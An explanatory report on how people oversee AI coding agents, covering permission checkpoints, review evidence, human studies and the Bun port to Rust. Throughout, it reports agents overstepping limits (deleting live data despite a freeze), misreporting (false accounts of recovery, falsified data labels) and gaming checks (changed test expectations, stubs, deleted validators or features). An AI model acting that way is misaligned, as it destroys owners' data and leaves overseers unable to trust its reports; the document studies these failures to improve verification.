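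According to Amazon, the agent's advice went through a person before it affected the system in this case, and that person did not stop it. The wiki would have been a poor way to check the advice. If the agent had read the page correctly, an engineer would have found that the page agreed with the advice, though its date might have suggested that it was outdated. To confirm that both were wrong, the engineer would have had to check the current state of the system. Requiring a senior engineer's approval would have helped if that person happened to know what had changed, but not if they relied on the same page.

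### Whether engineers catch a wrong diagnosis

Companies also use agents to diagnose system failures. Amazon's case closely resembles one in which an engineer acted on an agent's wrong diagnosis, but one incident can't show how often engineers catch such errors. Companies don't publicly report the bad advice their engineers reject, and neither the incident accounts nor the file-misuse reports give a detection rate for wrong diagnoses.

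An experimenter could measure how often engineers catch an agent's wrong diagnoses by planting some in a series of simulated failures. False alarms would be especially harmful in a real outage, because every minute engineers spend doubting a correct diagnosis prolongs it. Engineers can't put off reviewing a diagnosis until the next day when an online store's checkout is broken, as they could with a pull request.

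Engineers could also mistake a temporary recovery for proof that the agent's diagnosis was right. Suppose the shop's site slows down because a program gradually uses up all the memory. The agent blames a surge in traffic and recommends adding a server and restarting everything. The restart frees the memory, the site recovers, and the diagnosis looks right until the memory fills up again two days later. To catch the error, the engineer would have to check whether traffic had risen.

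### Requested and enforced checkpoints

A requested checkpoint is an instruction in the model's input, and it works only if the model doesn't attempt the forbidden action. An enforced checkpoint is built into the program around the model or into the live system, which blocks the action until a person approves it. Yan makes the same distinction about Yue's case, noting that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary.

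| Case | Checkpoint | What enforced it | What the person had to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | No changes without Lemkin's permission | Nothing | The missing records, after the deletion |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | No action until Yue agreed | Nothing | The deletions as they happened |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Requests for authorisation, and normally two sign-offs | Software, but with permissions that were too broad | Unclear |
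| Amazon's shopping site, March 2026 | The engineer's decision to follow the advice | The agent only advised | Advice based on an outdated wiki |

Dhanorkar and colleagues use the term "a priori control" for both settings and standing instructions, but the cases show that one can be much more effective than the other. Lemkin's freeze was a standing instruction, while Replit's separate databases are a setting. An agent with no connection to the live database can't change it, whether or not the model follows the freeze.

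Replit's recovery tool now has a small enforced checkpoint that requires a person to read a warning, type the word "restore" and select "Continue" before restoring a backup. The pause is worthwhile because, although the restore keeps the current data, getting it back takes help from Replit's support staff. But the person can still type the word without reading the warning or checking the backup's date. Enforcement guarantees that someone responds, but the high approval rates for permission prompts suggest that the person may only be ratifying the request.

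The software also has to identify which actions need a person. Yan built a program that applies the user's rules to an agent's requests before passing them to its tools. A language model classifies each tool by its description, for instance as one that deletes things or spends money. On 100 tools it had not seen before, many of them deliberately difficult, its label for the main type of action matched the human label 90% of the time. The program prompts the user when the classification is uncertain, but a wrong classification made with high confidence could let an action through under the wrong rule.

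This program checks what a tool can do, not the details of each request. In the shop, it would treat deleting one test order and deleting every order as the same kind of action. Both would run if the owner had allowed deletions so that the agent could tidy up. If the owner had chosen to be asked, a prompt would appear for each, and the owner would have to notice the difference.

Filters that look for dangerous commands can miss deletions, because an agent can delete a file in many ways. Zhong and colleagues list several commands besides the usual one, and found 52 reports in which a filter failed because it checked a command's wording rather than its effect. Withdrawing the agent's permission to delete anything in the live database avoids this problem, since the database blocks the deletion however the agent words the command. But a person then has to do the legitimate deletions or grant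 the permission for as long as the task takes.

### Asking the agent or reading the database

After a restore, an app's owner needs to know whether the data came back. The quickest way to find out is to ask the agent, but the agent's own mistake made the restore necessary, and it may never have checked the data. In 11% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues knew how the agent reacted, the agent gave a false account of what had happened, including made-up recovery steps in one case.

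Asking the agent to run a specific query is better than asking it whether the recovery worked. Replit's documentation suggests a prompt for users who want to know which database their app uses. With this prompt, the agent runs a read-only query, lists the tables, and shows the five newest rows, which the user can compare with the live app. The agent still chooses what to show from the result, however. The same guide explains how to open the live database in Replit's Database tool, where the user can see the rows directly instead of in the agent's message.

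The user also has to check the live database. Replit now keeps development and live data apart, so someone could inspect an intact development copy and conclude that the customers' records are safe. Finding five new rows does not show that the records are intact either, because hundreds of older ones could be missing.

In Lemkin's case, a count of 1,206 executives would have been a good start, but the agent had already shown that it could fill a database with fictional people. A better check is to look up real contacts from a list kept elsewhere, such as an old export. If a share f of the records is missing and the user picks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is

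1 − (1 − f)^k.

If a tenth of the records are missing, a reviewer who looks up ten names at random has a 65% chance of discovering the loss, and one who looks up thirty has a 96% chance. Looking up thirty names takes a few minutes, and the check works whether the agent is lying, mistaken or right.

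## Giving the reviewer evidence instead of a summary

An owner who checks a restored database by looking up thirty customers doesn't have to rely on the agent's report. A code reviewer could ask for similar evidence, such as a test result for each claim, and would presumably catch more errors that way. The two most direct comparisons of different kinds of evidence used review agents, not people. In both, evidence about one specific question helped much more than a longer record of the run. The experiments with human readers are small, and most involve agents that browse the web instead of writing code.

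### What a trajectory adds to the diff

Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, gave a review agent different material about the same code. Three coding agents each attempted 113 programming tasks, producing 339 implementations with their trajectories. A language model then compared each implementation with a reference solution and wrote the comments a good reviewer should make, 882 comments in total. The researchers measured recall, the share of these reference comments that the review agent also made.

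The review agent could always read the diff and the rest of the repository.

| Additional material | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 23.03% |
| The full trajectory | 25.87% |
| The full trajectory, consulted only after a first look at the code | 27.08% |
| Evidence that the review agent picked from the trajectory before reading the code | 27.83% |
| The user's request and the coding agent's messages, without any tool output | 29.03% |
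| Questions about the code, each linked to evidence in the trajectory | 30.35% |

The full trajectory helped least, apparently because the review agent retrieved only about 10% of the text. Most of a trajectory is command output, replaced code and abandoned attempts, so a reviewer who receives all of it still has to know where to look. For code by GPT-5.6 Sol, the full trajectory slightly lowered recall.

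The messages worked better, although they contain only what the user and the coding agent wrote. They can't prove that the code works, but they show what the agent assumed, and a reviewer can test those assumptions.

One of the tasks concerned cattrs, a Python library that turns plain data into typed objects. For example, it can turn a dictionary containing the text "1" into an object whose field x is the number 1. Developers can register a hook, their own function that cattrs should call whenever it builds a certain type of object. The task was to add a mode that keeps the valid fields when others fail to convert. Partway through, the coding agent wrote that it would build this mode as a separate code path that would still use the registered hooks to preserve custom behaviour.

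The review agent tested that statement by registering a hook that ignores its input and always returns an object containing 999. It then ran the text "1" through both paths. The old path returned 999, but the new one returned 1 because it converted the text directly and never called the hook.

The test worked because 999 could only have come from the hook. If the hook had converted the text normally, both paths would have returned 1 and the defect would have stayed hidden. The coding agent's statement looks like an honest error, since the agent was describing what it meant to build. The statement was useless as evidence that hooks worked, but the review agent learned from it exactly what to test.

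In the most successful method, the review agent prepared its questions before reading the code. Each important question cited the events that prompted it and named a place in the code, an input that might cause trouble and a short test. In one trajectory, a test had failed because the code gave priority to the wrong setting. The coding agent fixed this, and all 11 tests it had selected passed. But the review agent asked whether the fix also worked when one group of settings was nested inside another, and found that it didn't, because the code treated an unspecified setting as if it had been switched off.

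These linked questions helped most with serious problems. Recall rose from 22.9% to 40.4% for the 51 reference comments that explained why an implementation had failed its task.

Part of the improvement may come simply from knowing what the user wanted, which would help any reviewer. The review agent that saw only the diff did not receive the task description, while every other version included the user's request. Comparing the full trajectory with the messages is fairer because both include the request.

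Luo and colleagues did not check how many of the review agent's comments were wrong, but its higher recall did not come just from commenting more. Over the six combinations of coding agent and review software, it matched 574 reference comments with the linked questions and 428 with the diff alone, while making a similar number of comments (1,994 and 1,945).

The reference comments are also imperfect, because a reference solution is only one good way to do a task. In a test on 100 pull requests written by people, the method reproduced about 81% of what human reviewers had said.

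Even with the linked questions, the review agent missed about 70% of the reference comments. It also missed some that it had made when given only the diff, so the trajectory may draw attention away from other parts of the code. The typical cost per review rose from $0.36–$0.56 to $1.13–$2.06, and the time rose from about two minutes to three to seven minutes.

### Evidence of what is missing

A question drawn from the trajectory starts with something the coding agent wrote or did. If the agent never thought of a requirement, the trajectory may contain nothing to prompt a question about it, and the diff shows only the lines the agent changed.

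Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, collected 154 patches that an agent using GPT-5.4 wrote for problems in open-source Python projects. Of these, 101 failed the projects' official tests, and in 76 of those the agent had left out required behaviour. The researchers then asked whether older or smaller models could tell the good patches from the bad ones.

One problem came from Django, a framework for building websites. Its isnull filter should accept only True and False, and the agent added a check that rejects anything not equal to one of them. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so 1 still gets through. The diff has a sensible-looking check in the right place and a new test. Given only the diff, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, accepted the patch in all five votes. It also accepted the other eight patches with omissions among the 32 that the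 researchers used to design their study.

The full trajectory was not much better. Qwen-2.5-32B, a larger model, caught only 17% of omissions with it.

Guo and colleagues tested what would help by removing a piece of logic from each of 15 correct patches while keeping the code runnable. They then added a section telling the reviewing model what was missing. GPT-4.1's detection rate rose from 0.53 to 1.00 and Llama's from 0.07 to 1.00. An empty section with the same heading did not have this effect, so the models were using the information.

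The researchers could name the missing piece because they had removed it themselves, but an ordinary reviewer has to discover it. Asking the agent what it left out takes little effort, and in a separate test, 19 of 24 omissions that the researchers had introduced showed up in the agents' own reports. The question is worth asking, but an agent that reports no omissions may still have left something out.

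Software can also list everything that might be missing. Using lists that nobody had checked, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the defective patches among the 32 but also rejected 86% of the acceptable ones. If it reviewed 100 changes, 20 of them defective, and approved whatever it did not reject, it would turn away about 18 defective changes and 69 correct ones. About two of the 13 approved changes would be defective, so the defective share would fall from 20% to 14%, but the team would lose most of its correct work.

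Guo and colleagues call a disputed requirement "groundable" if an independent check can determine whether the code meets it. On another 122 patches, GPT-4.1 caught 69% of the defective ones when given unchecked lists, but also rejected 62% of the good ones. When they added the results of the official tests, it judged all 122 correctly.

However, the researchers had used the same official tests to decide which patches were defective, so the model only had to read the answer. In ordinary work, nobody has written a complete set of tests for a new request. The experiment shows how good the decisions could be if such tests existed.

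Some models could not even read the answer reliably. Qwen-2.5-72B still rejected 47% of the acceptable patches. The researchers examined 198 of its wrong rejections from a later run and found that 173 contradicted the evidence they cited. For example, the model reported that tests had failed while quoting a line that showed they had passed. People in the laboratory experiment also sometimes misread a result that exposed the defect. Guo and colleagues recommend that software act directly on a clear test result, without asking a small model to interpret it.

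They also built a version that works without official tests. A language model writes tests from the user's request and the patch, and the software first runs them on the old code. It discards any test that passes there, because the old code should lack the requested behaviour, and any test that fails for an irrelevant reason, such as a faulty setup. It then runs the remaining tests on the new code.

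When such a test still failed on the new code, the patch was defective 82% of the time, and when it passed, the patch was acceptable only 30% of the time. Because 74% of all patches in that group were defective, rejecting patches at random would have been right almost as often as rejecting those that failed. Guo and colleagues nevertheless regard the failures as strong evidence. The 82% would presumably be lower for an agent that made fewer mistakes.

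Passing a test is weak evidence that the agent met the request, because one test covers only part of it. Failing a test can also be misleading. In one case, the test required more than the user had asked for, and even the official solution failed it.

When the tests did not settle whether a patch was acceptable, the system passed it to Llama-3.1-8B, as it did with 85 of 121 patches. Overall, the system caught 76% of the defective patches and rejected 66% of the acceptable ones. The published rates imply that it approved 19 patches, of which 15 (79%) were defective. That is slightly worse than the 74% defect rate before review, so its approvals were no better than ratification. It did better on 59 patches by an agent using Gemini, 44 of which were defective. It approved about six of these, including three defective ones. Stronger reviewing models might improve both results.

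### What people do with the evidence

People may use evidence differently from language models, since they get tired but can also draw on their knowledge of what they want. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, looked at why explanations so often fail to improve decisions people make with AI advice. They argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, which even a clear account of the AI's reasoning may not do. They add that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

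*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) uses mazes because an explanation can make the AI's answer easier to check there than in many other tasks. The AI predicts which exit is correct, and in some conditions it also explains its prediction. Solving a large maze is slow, but if the explanation shows the route, a person only has to follow it and look for a wall in the way. The researchers propose that a good explanation reduces the effort of engaging with the task, so people have less reason to accept the AI's answer unchecked.

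In the discount case, a paragraph about how the agent redesigned the checkout would not save the colleague much work, because they would have to read the checkout code to find out whether the paragraph was right. A test that edits a basket and shows the final price is easier to check, more like a route through a maze.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants checked the work of an agent that used a browser to answer questions such as how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium.

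The second study compared three ways to summarise a run. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Participants were asked different questions with each design, which may explain some of the difference. But their explanations also suggest that the design mattered. Several who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can carry out a step of a sensible plan badly, and a flowchart doesn't show how it carried out each step.

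The third study compared an improved checklist with the agent's ordinary record. Each checklist item had a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross, with links to the relevant text and screenshots. Participants who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with the checklist and 271 seconds without it.

The checklist did not help participants catch more errors. Overall accuracy was 77% with the checklist and 73% without it, but the published averages imply that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers in each condition. The difference in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected when they used the ordinary record. Among those who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7 with the checklist.

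The green check marks may have contributed to this because they looked like the result of an independent inspection. The researchers had based them on the agent's own reasoning, so any requirement the agent wrongly recorded as complete also appeared as complete on the checklist.

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) uses the websites themselves as evidence. Its software picks out the pages an agent relied on and reopens them with the same searches and filters, so the user can scroll, click and change a setting. In one example, the agent had looked for the cheapest flat in Highland Park instead of Detroit, and the user could see and correct the mistake on the page.

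Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and submitted the answer they thought was right for each question. With HANSEL, they took an average of 130 seconds on the questions they got right, compared with 168 seconds when they had only the agent's answer, its steps and ordinary links. When the agent was wrong, they submitted the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Confidence again rose more than accuracy, from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7.

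The people without HANSEL often repeated the agent's search in their own browser, which was slow but effective and may explain why they did nearly as well as the people with it. They also knew that the researchers were watching and had asked for correct answers. At work they might have skipped the search, in which case easier access to evidence could make a larger difference.

On 96 recorded runs, HANSEL found 86% of the pages that people had marked as relevant and left out the rest. An empty list of evidence can also be informative, because the user can see from it that nothing has been checked. For example, an agent asked for the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum noted that it was answering from its own knowledge and had no page to show for the answer.

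*From Watching to Steering* (2026) is closer to code review. Twenty people who had used coding agents answered questions about ten recorded coding sessions, using either the ordinary log or a diagram of the run. The researchers conclude that the diagram helped people locate errors faster and more accurately. This suggests a better display can help with coding records too, but the participants answered set questions and did not have to decide whether to approve a run's result.

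*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use a computer. The choice of method had more effect on how many problematic actions users were exposed to than on how well users corrected them. Together, the human studies provide better evidence that reviewers save time than that they catch more errors. A reviewer who saves 40 seconds on one claim can spend them on another, but may instead stop early because the display has made them more confident.

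### Checking a change claim by claim

The colleague at the online shop could turn the agent's description into a short list of claims and ask for evidence for each. Besides the discount change, the table includes a clean-up of the order database because it needs a different kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence to ask for | Who produces it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A code applies only once, even if the customer edits the basket" | A test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code | The agent may write the test, but the project's server runs it | The test never failed on the old code, or failed for another reason |
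| "Staff discounts still work" | The price of an order with an unusual staff discount | The colleague | The staff discount happens to equal the ordinary one |
| "All tests pass" | A run of the whole suite on the submitted version | The project's server | The agent removed or weakened a test |
| "I deleted only the 40 test orders" | The database's record of deletions, compared with a list made beforehand | The database and the shop's owner | The agent can edit the record |

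Suppose a customer has £100 of goods and a voucher for 10% off. The right price is £90, but if the discount applies twice, the customer pays £81. The test should apply the voucher, go back to the basket, swap a blue mug for a red one at the same price, and expect £90. On the old code it gets £81 and fails. If it gets £90 on the new code, the change has fixed this case.

If the test swapped the mugs before entering the code, it would be useless, because the old and new versions would both charge £90. The agent could still truthfully report that it had added a test with an edited basket and that the test passed. The colleague would discover the problem only by running the test on the old version, where it should fail but would pass.

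The colleague also has to see that the test failed on the old code because the price was £81. A test that calls a function the agent has just added will fail on the old code simply because the function doesn't exist there.

The claim about staff discounts needs a distinctive test value, like the 999 that the hook returned. If the staff and ordinary discounts are both 10%, a £100 item comes to £90 whichever one the new code applies. If the staff discount is 37% instead, the right price is £63, and a price of £90 would show that the code had wrongly applied the ordinary discount.

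A count of 40 deleted orders is weak evidence that the agent deleted only test orders, because it could have deleted 39 test orders and one real one. The owner needs to compare the deleted order numbers with the list of test orders. That comparison shows little if the agent can edit the record of deletions, or if it compiled the list after deleting the orders.

None of this proves that the change is correct. The discount might still apply twice when the customer changes the delivery address, a case that nobody has made a claim about or tested. The list helps the colleague check the agent's claims, but the colleague still has to think about what the agent didn't mention.

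The project's server could do much of this work by running each new test on both versions and showing the colleague one line: "old code £81, new code £90". That takes seconds to read, so it reduces the effort of checking in the way that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe. The colleague still has to decide whether £90 is the right price and whether the test checks the right thing.

### When the agent writes its own evidence

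Asking for evidence is less useful if the agent can write that evidence itself. The Django patch included a new test that tried the number 1 and expected an error. A reader of the diff could easily take the test as proof that the agent had checked this case. The trajectory shows that the agent tried to run the test, but the testing tool found no tests to run, and the agent finished anyway. If the test had run, it should have failed and exposed the agent's mistake, because the patched code still accepted the number 1.

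In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant asked the web agent to order a pizza and some side dishes. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed this, but the browser showed only two. That line of the log was the agent's description of what it had done, though it looked like a record of events. The independent evidence was the cart, which was on the same screen.

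Neither case shows an agent inventing evidence on purpose. GPT-6 Astra came closer when it falsified data labels in a few of Apollo Research's simulated runs. A reviewer who asked for those labels would have received false ones.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) proposes that, in systems that run many agents, an agent's own report can mark work as ready for checking, but only independently observed evidence can mark it as complete. In one set of trials it describes, a model submitted work every time but had solved the problem in only 44% of cases, according to an outside check. A system that counted submissions as completed work would have been wrong more than half the time.

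Jarmak also ties each verdict to a particular version of the code, the checking software and the environment. If the agent changes a line after the tests pass, the changed code counts as a new candidate and needs a new verdict. This prevents an agent from applying an earlier pass to untested code.

The rule doesn't prevent an agent from changing the results that the tests expect, as Copilot did with the user-interface tests it couldn't get to pass. The new expectations may have been right, but the tests would pass on an independent server either way. A project can make such changes visible by also running the original tests on the new code and showing the reviewer every one that now fails. The reviewer then has a short list of changed expectations to accept or reject, with the old and new results for each.

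## Two projects in which nobody read all the code

If a server can test an agent's change and show the reviewer the results, people may not need to read the code at all. Some developers already want to write specifications, decide which checks the code must pass, and look only at the results.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a practitioner who went from committing a few hundred lines a week to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting agents. Nobody can read that much closely every week. Even the laboratory participants, who had only one short function to examine, missed most silent defects. A good check also runs again on every later version, without anyone having to reread the code.

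Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, are a precedent. After FORTRAN replaced much hand-written machine code in the 1950s, inspecting every instruction became less practical. Researchers instead developed standard test suites and correctness proofs, and later ran random programs through several compilers and compared the results.

Ferris and Bonilla warn that the analogy is limited. A FORTRAN program defines quite precisely what the machine should compute, whereas an agent has to guess at whatever a request leaves open and may change its own tests. The precedent should therefore hold best where something already defines the right behaviour in detail, which was true of only one of the two projects below.

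### A healthcare platform

The first project is a platform that a healthcare practice uses for scheduling, payroll and note-taking. Its operator had no formal software training and could not have built it alone. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her in June and August 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records.

For each feature, the operator described what she wanted and approved or revised the agent's proposed approach. The agent, which read a rulebook at the start of every session, then wrote the code. After the project's tests ran, a review agent that had not seen the development conversation examined the change. The operator then tried the feature in staging, a private copy of the platform, and decided whether to release it. File permissions and the system's design prevented the agents from accessing production data.

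She could also order a wider audit by newly started agents. For difficult decisions, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answered the same brief without seeing one another's answers. Agents could propose lessons for later sessions, but only the ones she approved went into the project's records.

When she confirmed a bug, the agent fixed it, searched for similar ones and, where appropriate, added a test for it. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. Tests were checked by recreating the failure they were meant to catch and confirming that they failed.

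Ferris and Bonilla compared the resulting checks with 84 items from three public lists of security weaknesses and the US health-privacy rules. Nobody had consulted these while writing the checks, yet the checks covered 69 of the items (82%). This suggests that learning from failures had produced fairly broad coverage, but it doesn't show that each check worked. The paper also doesn't count the defects that the tests and review agents caught.

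### Checks that misled the operator

Some of the checks were themselves faulty. Ferris and Bonilla do not report which new check followed each failure, so the last column gives a remedy that would have exposed or contained it.

| Check | What went wrong | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Backup monitors | They looked for intermediate steps, not a usable backup | Restore a backup and look up known records |
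| An audit | It stopped running without reporting a failure | Send an alert when the result does not arrive |
| A report of the pass rate | It left out checks that returned no result | Count results against a fixed list of checks |
| A monitor with automatic repair | It mistook slow but legitimate work for a failure | Ask a person before starting the repair |

The third fault is easy to overlook. If 15 of 20 checks pass and the other five never run, a report with this fault shows a pass rate of 100% instead of 75%. The fourth fault did the most damage, because the monitor disrupted the practice's operations by repeatedly trying to repair something that was not broken.

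The operator could see in staging whether a page worked, but not whether a backup was usable. All four failures were in parts of the system that she could observe only through software. An engineer who read the backup monitor's code might have noticed that it never tried to restore anything, so the operator's inability to read code probably mattered most in those parts.

This is one operator's experience, and she helped create the process the paper evaluates. The paper doesn't count defects or compare the process with another way of working, so the case can show how checks fail but not how safe the platform was.

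### Porting Bun in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript code outside a web browser. Anthropic bought it in December 2025, and Claude Code runs on it. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to port Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. He wanted to end a long series of crashes and memory leaks. Rust would prevent many of them, either by refusing to compile the faulty code or through its automatic clean-up.

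Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), the Rust port added just over a million lines in 11 days. Reading all of them before the merge would have meant reading about 92,000 lines a day.

Sumner ran about 50 workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Typically one agent wrote code, two review agents looked for faults, and another agent applied the corrections. The review agents saw the diff but not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case they noticed that new code, which had compiled without errors, would free a block of memory while a library was still using it.

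Bun's existing test suite did most of the checking that would otherwise have required reading the code. The suite is written in TypeScript, so it could run on both the Zig and the Rust version. On one Linux system it contained 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million comparisons. Two days after the first run on the project's servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms.

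He did read some of the code. Before the port began, he spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and he read the resulting guide. During the port, he read the workflows' output, checked that the review agents were catching real discrepancies, and compared "a lot of the code" side by side with the original. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were running and not being skipped, and tried some commands himself.

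Sumner used what he found to correct the process. When he asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced difficult functions with stubs (empty stand-ins), and others wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the review agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both habits stopped within hours.

Reading a random sample of files can reveal an agent's bad habits, but it will miss most isolated errors. If agents had put stubs in 5% of the files, someone who read 60 of them would have a 95% chance of finding at least one stub. If only one of Bun's 1,448 source files contained a defect, a sample of 60 would include that file only about 4% of the time.

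### Defects after the tests passed

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one. The team had fixed all of them. Many came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

One bug involved an assertion that also added a file to a list. In Bun's Zig code, the assertion ran in every build. The agents used a Rust assertion that the compiler removes from the version users receive, so in that version the file was never added and some web projects failed to reload properly. The debug build that developers use still worked.

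Another came from an agent setting a block size to 64 instead of the original 2,048. The agent wrote in a comment that the value was a placeholder until a later phase. The change reduced the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the limit and crashed. Two review agents had examined every line, and all the tests had passed. A person who read the comment would have had good reason to ask whether the later phase ever happened.

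Nineteen regressions is a small number for a million lines, but it includes only those found before the first stable release. Claude Code had used the Rust version since 17 June. Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, confirmed this by finding 563 Rust source file names in his own copy. Millions of people may have run the new code without trouble, but one application uses only the parts of Bun it needs.

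Some defects don't change a program's output, at least at first. *Rust on My Bun* quotes the title of a GitHub issue, according to which the merged code fails basic checks with Miri, a tool that looks for undefined behaviour. These are operations for which the language guarantees no particular result. Code that contains them can pass every test today and misbehave after a compiler update. Sumner reports that Miri now runs on a growing part of the code. An unofficial changelog, *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), lists fixes for 36 security issues in the week of the merge, but it does not distinguish errors introduced by the port from older ones.

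The 11 days were the time it took to pass the tests. After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of automated security review. It also fed generated input to Bun's parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 pull requests for people to review. The stable release, *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge, though it also included many new features.

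Two critics doubt that the port was as cheap as it looks. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, points out that Sumner's estimate of $165,000 for model use leaves out the test servers and months of later work by staff and agents. He counted 2,475 open pull requests from the project's bot in late July, nearly twice as many as 18 days earlier. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, reports that the project had more than 5,000 open pull requests in total by mid-August. These counts suggest that agents were proposing changes faster than the project could deal with them, though they don't measure defects. Sumner has an interest in defending the port, since he works for the company that sells Claude.

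### What a working original provides

Anyone who suspects a fault in a port can compare its behavior with the original program's, without working out the right answer beforehand. Prisma, a company that runs customers' applications on Bun, did this with a memory leak. Its script passed a 900 MiB memory limit after about 96 repetitions on the old version, but completed 4,096 repetitions on the Rust version and peaked at about 118 MiB.

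The online shop could use the same method if an agent translated its checkout into another language. It could run 10,000 past orders through both versions, and if only 12 totals differed, a person would check those orders. But if both versions applied some discounts twice, the totals would match and nobody would notice the error. The Bun port copied an error of this kind from the Zig code, and the smaller filename limit then exposed it.

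Someone also has to decide whether a difference is a fault. One of Bun's tests contained data nested 25,000 levels deep and expected an error. The Rust version used less memory per level and read the data successfully, an improvement that made the test fail. Changing the test is reasonable in that case, but an agent could use the same excuse to hide a real fault. Critics cited in Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* claim that some tests were adapted so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says no tests were skipped or deleted, but that doesn't rule out the critics' claim, because a team can change what a test expects without doing either.

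Users face the same question after a release. A Japanese developer who moved two programs from Bun 1.3.14 to 1.4.4 found that four things broke, according to エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026). One was a settings file that the old version accepted and the new one rejects because it parses the format more strictly. The stricter parsing looks deliberate, but a comparison of the two versions would flag it just like a regression.

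The healthcare platform had no earlier version to compare with. If its payroll feature calculated holiday pay in an unexpected way, the written specification might not mention the case, and only the operator could decide whether the result was wrong. People checking a port mostly judge whether the comparison was thorough and which differences are acceptable, but with a new product they also have to decide what the right result is, because a test suite can't decide that.

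The two projects also differ in how well people understand the code afterwards. Sumner kept the structure of the Zig code so that his team would recognise it. Ferris and Bonilla cite an experiment in which coding agents helped people finish a first task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. They lost most of their advantage when they had to extend the program without an agent. Passing tests doesn't guarantee that code is maintainable either. In METR's study, maintainers rejected patches that had passed the tests.

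### An outside checker

A project can also get checks from outside the agent. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, tested CodeAssure, a commercial tool that checks for violations of a project's own rules, such as a ban on one part of the program using another. She planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests from ten open-source projects and added five correct pull requests. Three Claude models worked on each request five times alone and five times with CodeAssure's findings.

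Runs counted as successful if the agent removed every planted defect and the code still compiled and kept its feature.

| Model | Successful repairs alone | Successful repairs with the checker | Correct requests edited alone | Correct requests edited with the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 64% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 80% | 0% |

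When Fable worked alone, it deleted the feature in the remaining 20% of its runs on correct requests. A person who asks an agent to double-check its own correct work may therefore get another change to review, possibly a worse one. With the checker, the agents left the code unchanged in all 75 runs.

The zeros partly reflect a difference in instructions. Agents working alone had to review the change and fix any problems, while the others had to fix only what the checker found. It found nothing, and almost any agent would stop when given an empty list. A comparison with GitHub Copilot's code review is more informative. Two of the models received Copilot's comments on the same correct requests, and each edited the code in 12 of 15 runs. The checker did better because it raised no false alarms, but five correct requests are too few to estimate its false alarm rate.

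Wynter's company sells the checker, and she had configured it for each project, including the kinds of rules she broke. Nine free tools without those rules found only eight of the 31 defects. The result mainly shows how useful it is to write a project's rules in a form that software can check.

Agents can satisfy a rule without doing what its author wanted. Working alone, Fable removed the new feature along with the defect in 44 of 125 runs. It never did so with the full checker, but it did in 17 runs when Wynter turned off only the checker's test for deleted files. That test did not cover smaller deletions. In two Python pull requests, agents resolved a forbidden connection between two parts of the program by deleting a validator, a piece of code that rejects bad data. Wynter found 21 such cases and four stubs by building the repaired code and inspecting the diffs. A person who looked only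 at the checker's results would have accepted them.

In one request, the checker reported only one of four broken calls to a function. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed only that call, although it had repaired all four every time it worked alone.

### Checks that repeat a misunderstanding

A check is of little use if the agent that wrote it misunderstood the request. Suppose the shop's owner asks for vouchers to work once per order, but the agent takes this to mean once per customer. It writes code that rejects a returning customer's voucher, and a test that checks for the rejection. The test passes, and a review agent built on the same model may well misread the request in the same way.

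Ferris and Bonilla cite research in which models given faulty code in their instructions wrote less accurate tests that caught fewer bugs. In both projects, the routine reviewers were Claude models, like the agents that wrote the code. Starting a review agent with a fresh context keeps it from seeing the coding agent's reasoning, but both can still miss the same errors. The Bun port was less exposed to this risk because its test suite existed before the agents began.

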